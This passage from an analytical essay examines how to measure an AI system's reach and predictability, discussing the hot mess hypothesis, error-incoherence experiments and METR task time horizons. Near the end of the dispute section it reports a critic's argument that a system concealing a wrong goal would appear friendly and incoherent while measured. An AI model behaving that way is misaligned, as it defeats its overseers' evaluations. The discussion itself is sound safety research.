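V_model is the variance in scores due to lasting differences between models, and V_fit is the variance due to some models happening to suit some harnesses. If both are 4, reliability is 4 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.5 with one harness and 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8 with four. Extra tasks cannot raise either figure. A harness that helps every model equally does not affect the ranking if every model uses it.

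The other reply is to accept that reach belongs to the system together with its tools. Flint takes a similar view when he treats a person and the economy as one optimizing system. The program with three switches would then have more reach than the program with one, and the physicist would have lost reach by becoming paralysed.

A combination of model and harness seems easier to measure than the model itself, judging by Hardy and colleagues' figures. Across the benchmarks they analysed, the reliability of rankings was between 0.94 and 0.99 for particular combinations, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models. A good fit between a model and its harness benefits someone buying the combination, but it is a source of error when the aim is to find out which model is better.

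The second reply is right about reach but gives up part of the claim that reach is intelligence. People who say the paralysed physicist is still intelligent understand how much the physicist can do. Holding the tools fixed stays closer to the ordinary meaning of intelligence, but only the tools a system starts with should be held fixed. A physicist who builds a better telescope deserves credit for what it reveals. A king who won the throne through skill may likewise deserve credit for what it lets him do, but a king who inherited it does not.

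### Variables that always reset to zero

Two observers who agree about the tools may still describe the same system with different variables. This matters for Flint's definition, which compares a large basin of attraction with a small target set. A reader of his essay pointed out that anyone can enlarge the basin by adding variables that only return to zero.

The heater with 682 states has 186 in its target set, so the ratio is 3.7. If we add an imaginary switch that may start at 0 or 1 but always goes to 0 at the next step, there are 1,364 starting states but still only 186 final ones, so the ratio doubles to 7.3. With ten such switches, it is 682 × 1,024 ÷ 186, or about 3,755. Adding switches can raise the ratio without limit, but it doesn't make the room any warmer.

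The example is partly realistic. A program that only sets a number to 0 turns 256 possible starting values into one if the number has 8 bits, and about 18 quintillion (1.8 × 10¹⁹) into one if it has 64. The measure rates the second program 56 bits higher, but the program isn't that much better at anything we care about.

Infinite state spaces bring a related problem. As *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* notes, a program that finds a square root may start from any positive number and finish in a small range around the answer, yet the two infinite sets contain equally many numbers. Measuring lengths instead of counting makes the answer depend on the scale. Suppose a device takes any sound between 100 and 1,600 hertz and lowers it to between 100 and 200. The range shrinks by a factor of 15 in hertz, from 1,500 to 100, but only by a factor of 4 in octaves, from four to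 one. An engineer could reasonably choose to measure in hertz and a musician in octaves.

### Choosing the simplest description

The natural fix is for the observer to apply Occam's razor and leave out the imaginary switches, because they make the description of the heater longer without improving any prediction of the room's temperature.

This has to be a strict rule, because observers who could add variables could still inflate the score even if the length of their description were subtracted from it. For example, an observer could add a million imaginary switches by writing "a million switches that reset to zero". The number takes 20 bits in binary and the rest of the phrase takes a fixed amount, but the switches add a million bits to the score.

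The strict rule works well against padding, but the result still depends on the observer's choices. The shortest description depends on the language, just as the shortest program depends on the reference machine. It also depends on what the description is for. Someone who only wants to be warm can leave out the humidity, but a piano owner has to include it. If the heater also dries the air to a steady level, the piano owner will credit it with more control than the other person will.

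Daniel C's *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* also offers a reply from physics. The laws of physics are reversible at the smallest scale, so two different states of the whole world never turn into the same one. If a switch ends at 0 wherever it started, the difference must survive somewhere else, perhaps as heat in the surroundings or as a record in the machine's memory. A machine that already holds a record of the switch's position can reset it without adding to the total entropy, but it must have got that record somehow. Adding real variables that reset therefore always requires a physical change elsewhere, either during the reset or earlier, when the machine got its record.

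This excludes imaginary switches but still counts useless real ones. A manufacturer could fit a heater with a million memory cells that clear themselves every second, which would use some electricity without making the heater more intelligent. Daniel C also proposes measuring the entropy of a state by the length of the shortest program that can produce a description of it, so that the entropy does not depend on anyone's beliefs. But someone still has to group the microscopic states into larger ones and choose a computer to run the program. Daniel C cites an argument that the choice among realistic computers matters little, so the grouping is the larger difficulty.

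A more promising approach is to look for variables that different observers would each find. Suppose two thermometers in a room always agree on the whole degrees, but their digits after the decimal point are unrelated random noise. Either thermometer alone gives the temperature in whole degrees, and that number accounts for everything the two readings have in common. *Natural Latents* (2025) calls such a variable a natural latent and proves that such variables can be translated between observers' models. It also notes that they do not always exist. When they do, "the temperature of the room" is at least less arbitrary than an imaginary switch, though observers can still disagree about whether temperature is what matters.

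The objection is weaker than it seems in one respect, because padding the description doesn't change the difference between two systems' scores, as long as the observer describes both in the same way. Suppose another system brings the same 682 states down to 93 instead of 186. Its target set is half the size, so it scores one bit more than the heater. If we add ten imaginary switches to both descriptions, both scores rise by 10 bits and the difference is still one bit. The ratio between the scores does change, so statements like "twice as much control" depend on the padding.

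### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this objection. They take agency to be a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and adopt an account that sets four conditions for it. They argue that an observer can check each condition only after making some choice that the system does not determine. They call these choices together a *reference frame*.

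The system must have a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, if a program learns with a neural network, an observer could draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers. For reach, the boundary determines whether the three switches belong to the program, so the dispute over tools is one dispute about where to draw the boundary.

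A further condition is that the system be the source of its own actions. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we say its operator did it, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. Researchers have a method for identifying agents from a diagram of what causes what, but Abel and colleagues point out that the result depends on which variables the diagram includes. Reach doesn't strictly need this condition, because it depends only on whether changing a system's actions would change the result. But an observer still has to decide what counts as one of the system's actions.

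The third condition is a goal. Abel and colleagues observe that any behaviour fits some goal. A rock may have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 °C may have the goal of doing exactly that. More formally, if every outcome has zero value for a system, all its possible actions are equally good, so whatever it does is the best it could have done. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, an observer needs a further principle, such as preferring the goal that best helps to predict the system. Measures of reach take the goal as an input, so they already depend on the observer's choice of goal.

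Finally, the system must adapt what it does to what it senses. A thermostat turns the heating on when it is cold and off when it is warm, so its output adapts. But its rule stays the same, so an observer who counts only a change of rule as adaptation will say that it never adapts. The observer's definition of adaptation also affects what counts as taking something into account.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They have not defined a reference frame mathematically or proved that agency depends on one, and they leave the relation between agency and intelligence open. They show that different choices of reference frame are possible, but not that all of them are equally good. They mention Dennett's intentional stance as a possible way to choose.

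A quantity can be real even if it depends on a frame. A passenter who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Reach can be converted this way only in special cases, such as subtracting 10 bits for ten imaginary switches. If we know that a program removes 1 bit of uncertainty with one switch, we can't work out what it would do with different tools unless we know more about the program. So a measurement of reach can be objective once the frame is fixed, but we may not be able to infer much from it about reach in other frames.

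### When neither system has the larger reach

Even observers who agree on the tools, the variables and the goal may be unable to say which of two systems has more reach if one handles more space and the other handles more time. For example, an emergency system can keep 1,000 rooms within a degree of 20 °C for 10 days, until its fuel runs out. Another system can keep a single room in that range for 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

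Multiplying rooms by days gives 10,000 for each system, so they tie. Multiplying is itself a choice of weights, because it treats a tenfold increase in space as worth exactly as much as a tenfold increase in time. We can show the weights by counting one point for each factor of ten. The emergency system then has 3 points for space and 1 for time, and the single-room system has 0 and 4.

| System | Equal weights | Space counts double | Time counts double |
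|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rooms for 10 days | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 room for 10,000 days | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 1,000 rooms for 10,000 days | 7 | 10 | 11 |

The system in the last row scores highest under all three weightings because it matches or beats the others in both space and time. Comparing systems this way gives what mathematicians call a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs and leaves others, such as the first two systems, unranked. Levin can say that a person has a larger cognitive light cone than a tick without choosing weights, because the tick's outline fits inside the person's.

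The more dimensions two systems are compared on, the less likely it is that one is ahead on all of them. If ranks on different dimensions were independent and there were no ties, one system would be ahead on both of two dimensions half the time. With d dimensions the chance is 2 ÷ 2ᵈ, which is 1 in 32 for the six that Pezzulo and Levin list. Real abilities often increase together, so the true figure is probably higher.

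An observer can also narrow the question by counting a system as optimizing only up to some time T, as Flint suggests in *The ground of optimization*. If T is 10 days, the emergency system keeps more rooms warm than the other two systems in the table. If T is 100 days, only those two still keep any room warm. The answer is definite for each T, but someone has to choose T.

### Comparisons that survive

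The safest comparison is between two systems with the same tools, variables and goal, where one handles every condition the other handles and some that the other can't. Suppose two programs control identical heaters in identical rooms. Both receive the same weather forecast, but only one uses it. If that program keeps its room within the target temperature band whenever the other does, and also when the temperature outside drops by 20 degrees in an hour, it has more reach. We don't have to decide whether the heater is part of the program, since both programs have the same one. Adding imaginary switches would change both descriptions equally, and we don't have to weight the conditions because one program's range contains the other's.

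The result applies to that kind of heater. If both rooms had a far more powerful one, the program that ignores the forecast might reheat its room just as quickly after the cold arrives, and the two programs would tie.

We can also measure what tools add by changing them while keeping the program the same. GPT-5.3 codex's rise from 48.6% to 82.5% is a result of this kind. Or we can compare complete systems for a particular job, where it may not matter whether a robot succeeds because of its software or its wheels.

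None of these comparisons ranks the king and the physicist overall. A useful test would be to give both the same ministers, information and legal powers, plus any aids the physicist needed to communicate, and measure how well each achieved the same aims. That would compare them only at governing, and they might rank differently in a laboratory.

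## Does behaviour stay predictable as a system handles more of the world?

Giving the king and the physicist the same powers would show what each achieved on one occasion. Reach also requires the result to be repeatable, which may become harder as a system handles more of the world. Suppose a heating system always keeps the same 9 of its 10 rooms within a degree of 20 °C. Its owners extend it to 1,000 rooms, and on any given day 600 of them are in that range.

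If the same 600 rooms are warm every day, the system's reach has grown from 9 rooms to 600. But if a different 600 are warm each day, with no pattern anyone can find, each room has only a 60% chance of being warm and no tenant can count on it. The system now affects a hundred times as many rooms, but under a definition that requires a predictable result in each room, it has not become more intelligent. An owner who cares only about the total might disagree, because the total is still predictable.

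If most real systems became erratic as they grew more capable, many of the things that people consider most intelligent would have low reach. The definition would then do badly on Carnap's criterion of similarity to ordinary use.

### The hot mess hypothesis

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He was challenging a common worry that a machine far more intelligent than people would relentlessly pursue a slightly wrong goal, with disastrous results. Sohl-Dickstein thought this worry assumed that very intelligent machines would also be very consistent. He pointed out that humans, who seem to be the most intelligent animals, change their goals, hold conflicting ones and sabotage themselves.

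There was no accepted way to measure coherence, so he asked 14 people he knew for their judgements. All had a PhD or were working towards one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, which gave 60 entities. Five people, including one of those four, ranked all 60 by intelligence. The remaining six ranked them by coherence. Nobody did both rankings or knew the hypothesis, and each person received the list in a random order.

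The question about intelligence asked how capable each entity was, leaving aside how well it used its abilities. Sohl-Dickstein phrased the question about coherence in three ways:

- how well one can explain the entity's behaviour as trying to optimise a single fixed utility function
- how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals
- how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

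In Sohl-Dickstein's pilot survey, entities that judges ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. This held separately among living creatures, organisations and AI models. AI models also ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. The judges mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein described the results as only suggestive.

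Part of the result may come from how the lists were made. People listing well-known organisations will tend to leave out any that are neither intelligent nor coherent, because such organisations rarely become well known. This can make the two qualities look negatively correlated on the list even if they are unrelated among organisations in general. This explanation works less well for animals, which people know about for other reasons.

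### What the judges may have meant by coherence

A comment on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the survey's three phrasings concern different properties. The first two suggest a system that wants one simple, well-defined outcome, while the third is about whether a system's parts work against one another. A doctor who also paints, coaches football and campaigns for cheaper housing has goals that are hard to sum up, but may pursue them all without undermining any. Someone who makes the same resolution every January and drops it every February has a simple goal but keeps undermining it. This second person does better on the first two phrasings, and the doctor does better on the third.

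Sohl-Dickstein himself pointed out that people may understand fewer of a crow's actions than a sea anemone's, so the crow may look less coherent when it is only harder to follow. The survey therefore measures how easily people can explain an entity by a simple goal more than how predictable its results are. In the airport example, the visitor could not have summed up the friend's aims in life but still knew where the car would end up.

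The blogger Gwern objected to the conclusion, not the measurements. A human is much less coherent than an amoeba in the survey's sense, but people kill millions of amoebas when they pour bleach down a drain. The US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence, but it still passes laws that bind both Gwern and Sohl-Dickstein. Gwern argued that lower coherence would make powerful systems safe only if coherence fell fast enough to offset the growth in power, and the survey doesn't measure how fast either changes.

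Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for this possibility, suggesting that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effective capability of 9. One with a capability of 1,000 that applies only 30% of it coherently has an effective capability of 300, over 30 times as much, despite being much less coherent.

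Another critic suggested dropping coherence and asking how much influence a system exerts on its surroundings. Roads and helicopters would almost never arise by accident, so their existence shows that humans have enormous influence, however incoherent individual humans are. This measure is useful for judging how dangerous a system could be. It is less useful for defining intelligence, because reach counts only influence that leads to a predictable result, so a system with little reach can still do a great deal of harm.

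### Measuring scatter in AI models' errors

Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later used experiments instead of judges. *The Hot Mess of AI* splits error into squared bias and variance, as described earlier, and defines error-incoherence as the share of error due to variance. The team gave a model the same questions at least 30 times and measured how much its errors varied.

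They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, 500 bugs to fix in real software, and questions about how a model would behave in situations that matter for safety. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every try.

For the software faults, the team recorded which automatic tests each repair passed. Suppose a pass counts as 1, a failure as 0, and the target is 1. A model that passes a given test on half its tries averages 0.5. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and its variance is also 0.25, so its total error is 0.5 and its error-incoherence is 50%. A better model that passes the same test on 90% of its tries has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09. Total error falls to 0.1, but error-incoherence rises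 to 90%.

For a single test scored this way, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, which is the chance that a model would pass if it tried again after failing.

A better heater can also have a higher error-incoherence. Suppose a room should be at 20 °C. An old heater leaves it at 21 °C half the time and at 23 °C the other half. The average is 22, so the squared bias is 4, the variance is 1 and the error-incoherence is 1 ÷ 5 = 20%. A new heater leaves the room at 19.5 or 20.5 °C, equally often. It has no bias and a variance of 0.25, so its error-incoherence is 100%. But its total error is 0.25, compared with 5 for the old heater, and it always keeps the room within one degree of 20.

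### Longer reasoning

Across all tasks and leading models tested, error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning a model wrote or the number of actions it took. Difficulty could explain part of this, since models reason longer on harder questions and also get more of them wrong.

To separate the two, the team took repeated tries at the same question and compared the longer half with the shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more scattered. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because the difference can't be due to harder questions or to the arithmetic that links error-incoherence to the pass rate.

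Changing the models' settings to allow more reasoning improved accuracy, and it slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. A long attempt may therefore be a sign of erratic behaviour rather than its cause. If so, an observer could treat a long attempt as a warning that another try might end differently.

The paper suggests that variance builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. Suppose a person walks towards a door with closed eyes, and each step drifts about 1 cm to the left or right at random. The typical deviation is √100 = 10 cm after 100 steps, and a metre after 10,000. If the walker looks before every step and corrects half of the deviation so far, the typical deviation settles at about 1.2 cm, however long the walk. A thermostat uses the same kind of correction. With it, a longer task need not have a less predictable result.

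Averaging is another kind of correction. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and combined them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. If squared bias is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging three answers reduces the variance to 0.1 and error-incoherence to 50%. But averaging requires starting again from the same situation, which an agent usually can't do after it has sent an email or deleted a file.

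### Larger models

The results for model size are mixed. The team grouped 5,700 general knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group. On the easiest questions, their remaining errors were also less scattered. On the hardest, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The pattern was similar for Google's Gemma 3 models, but error-incoherence did not rise for Meta's Llama 3 models on the hardest general knowledge questions.

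In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks from scratch. The task was to reach the lowest point of a four-dimensional mathematical valley, with some slopes much steeper than others. A hand-written program walked downhill in steps of equal length, and the team recorded 20,000 of its walks, each 4,096 steps long. Networks with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) learned to predict the program's next step from its position. Each network then walked 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

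Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. The team concluded that the networks learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably. The smallest networks stopped partway, which kept their variance low.

Unlike in the other experiments, the scatter here comes from differences between starting points. The networks always chose their most likely output, so a network would take the same path every time it started from the same point. That makes the experiment a fairly direct test of robustness in Flint's sense, meaning how well a system reaches its target from many different states. On that reading, the larger networks did better because they finished closer to the target on average, even though their error-incoherence was higher.

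### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes the same point about the measure with an extreme example. A model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand makes tiny errors, but it counts as extremely incoherent because more than 99.9% of its error is variance. A rock, or a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything, counts as perfectly coherent. The critique argues that the paper switches between this technical meaning of incoherence and the ordinary one, in which an incoherent agent can't carry out a plan.

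It also disputes how the paper presents the results on model size. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell as the models grew on four of the five question groups and rose slightly only on the hardest. The critique regards the upward slopes for Qwen3 as noise. It adds that the small networks in the valley experiment missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal, so their bias is weak evidence about whether a capable AI would pursue the wrong goal.

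One of the paper's authors replied in the comments and agreed with some of this. The author said that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that the team had measured something like "cross-sample error-consistency", not how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within one attempt fit together. The author also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially about superintelligent systems.

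The team then revised its work, and the paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". The online summary of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence inconsistent. It describes the results as "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. It says the effect of longer tasks is the most robust finding, and notes that the method only works when there is a well-defined right answer.

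Other readers defended the research. One argued that a very capable system with the wrong goal would know how to pursue it, so it would tend to fail the same way each time. Scattered failures would be some evidence that a system is not of this kind. This argument is reasonable if the system acts on its goal during the test, but the critic replied that a system hiding its goal would look friendly and "incoherent" while it was being measured.

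Another comment pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect rock, paper, scissors player chooses at random, playing each option a third of the time, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. Someone who compared the player's moves with one "correct" move would see high variance and might call the player a mess. This is another reason to judge predictability by outcomes rather than steps, since the player's average result over a thousand games is easy to predict even though each move is not.

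### How long a task a model can finish

Error-incoherence describes the kind of errors a system makes but not how much it can do before they become common. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this by the length of the tasks a model can complete at a fixed success rate, where length is the time a human expert takes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed four times out of five.

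To find these figures, METR pays experienced professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task about six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human times at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

This puts predictability inside the measure, as reach requires. It answers how far the range of tasks extends while success stays at a stated rate, and the answer depends heavily on that rate:

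| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 13.8 |

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's pair for GPT-5. The second pair comes from a larger set of tasks, so the growth between the rows is only approximate. Even so, the 50% horizon grew about sixfold and the 80% horizon only about two and a half times. On these figures, the length of task a model could *sometimes* finish grew faster than the length it could usually finish. METR says that the long-run trends at the two rates are very similar, so this may turn out to be a feature of one model or of the fitted curve.

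Users may want far more than 80% reliability. If we extend the curve that passes through both of GPT-5's figures, its horizon is about 4 minutes at 95% and half a minute at 99%. METR does not publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and the estimates would be sensitive to any faulty tasks.

A system that succeeds on 50% of tasks may still give the same result every time on many of them. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and gives mixed results on the rest. Suppose each mixed task has a 50% chance of success. Someone who knows only a task's length then has 1 bit of uncertainty about the result. Also knowing which third the task belongs to reduces this to about a third of a bit on average, because only the mixed tasks remain uncertain.

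The error-incoherence of these tasks is about 17% (0.25 ÷ 1.5). The always-failed third contributes an error of 1 per task with no variance, and the mixed third contributes an error of 0.5 per task, of which 0.25 is variance. Most of GPT-5's error at this length is therefore consistent, and an observer who learned which tasks it can't do could avoid most of its failures. This is the same distinction as with the 600 warm rooms.

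### How certain the newest horizons are

The longest horizons are the least certain. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tasks were becoming too easy to tell the best models apart. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. By May, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

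ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that plausible systematic errors in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the time it takes for horizons to double changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The same proportional increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in this range, where a small improvement in a model can lengthen its horizon a lot.

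### What human time does and doesn't measure

A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, because models are often several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in two hours, because METR's experts come to each task without the background knowledge that someone builds up in a job.

The horizon mainly measures difficulty, particularly how much work a model can complete when each step depends on earlier ones. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often know how to do each step but struggle to complete a long sequence of them. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them separately. Fixing a complicated program, where each repair exposes another fault, can count as a long task.

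A model's horizon leaves out most of what Levin's outline measures. Suppose two faults each take an expert one hour to fix, one in a student's private calendar and the other in software that controls a city's water supply. Fixing the second fault affects far more of the world, but both count equally towards the model's horizon. A task that takes eight hours may concern events next week or a century from now. A system that handles a thousand separate problems at once has a wider effect than one that handles a single problem, but it does not have a longer horizon.

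The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR chose ones with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and it found that models do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark results with OpenAI's and Google's records of how AI performs on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections are not direct METR measurements, and the companies' tasks are different, so the gap can't all be due to unreliability. But it shows that a horizon on one kind of task can be a very poor predictor of the horizon on another.

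METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

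### Easy questions and consistent answers

A system can be unpredictable even on tasks well within its abilities. It may fail on easy tasks only now and then, so a single test may hardly show the problem.

Suppose a model takes an exam of questions that are easy for people and answers 97% correctly on a single try. The examiners then give it the same exam five times and count a question as correct only if the model gets it right every time.

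If the model always failed on the same 3% of questions, it would answer the other 97% correctly however many times it took the exam. If it instead had an independent 3% chance of failing each question on each try, it would answer about 86% of the questions (0.97⁵) correctly on all five tries and fail at least once on the other 14%. A user could learn which questions to avoid in the first case but not in the second.

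Small changes in wording can also cause failures. *The Hot Mess of AI* cites work by Romanou and colleagues, who found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can lower a model's accuracy by up to 12%. A measure of reach has to count such failures, because a system that handles a wide range of conditions is less useful if it fails unpredictably within that range.

### Which kind of predictability the evidence concerns

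*The Hot Mess of AI* is mostly about consistency, meaning whether a system gives the same result when the same situation repeats. Romanou and colleagues reworded prompts, which tests whether the result stays the same when conditions change slightly. That is closer to the observer's sense of "predictable", meaning that someone who knows the conditions can anticipate the result. The valley experiment is also closer to this sense, because it varied the starting point instead of repeating attempts from the same one.

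Time horizons also concern predictability in the observer's sense. A user can use them to estimate the success rate at a given task length, but could often predict better by learning which tasks of that length a model always fails. The 2023 survey gives only indirect evidence about this sense, because it recorded how easily people thought they could explain an entity by its goals, and people can be wrong about that.

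The remaining sense of predictability is whether a system can predict the world, including its own failures. None of this evidence tests it directly. *Hot Mess* asked the leading models to give a probability for each possible answer, but used the replies to split error into bias and variance, not to check whether the models could predict their own errors. An agent that recognised which cases it was likely to get wrong could ask for help with them, and so become more predictable to its users without getting better at the task.

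These studies vary how long a model reasons, how large it is, or how hard its task is. They don't increase how much of the world a single system controls, as the owners did with the 1,000 rooms. An experiment could do this by giving the same AI agent 10, 100 and 1,000 machines to run, with the same goal for each machine and the same range of disturbances in every trial. If the agent kept 95% of the machines within their limits at every scale, and its failures followed a pattern that an observer could learn, its reach would have grown with its influence. If the success rate fell as the number of machines grew, the experiment would show how many the agent could run before it became unreliable.
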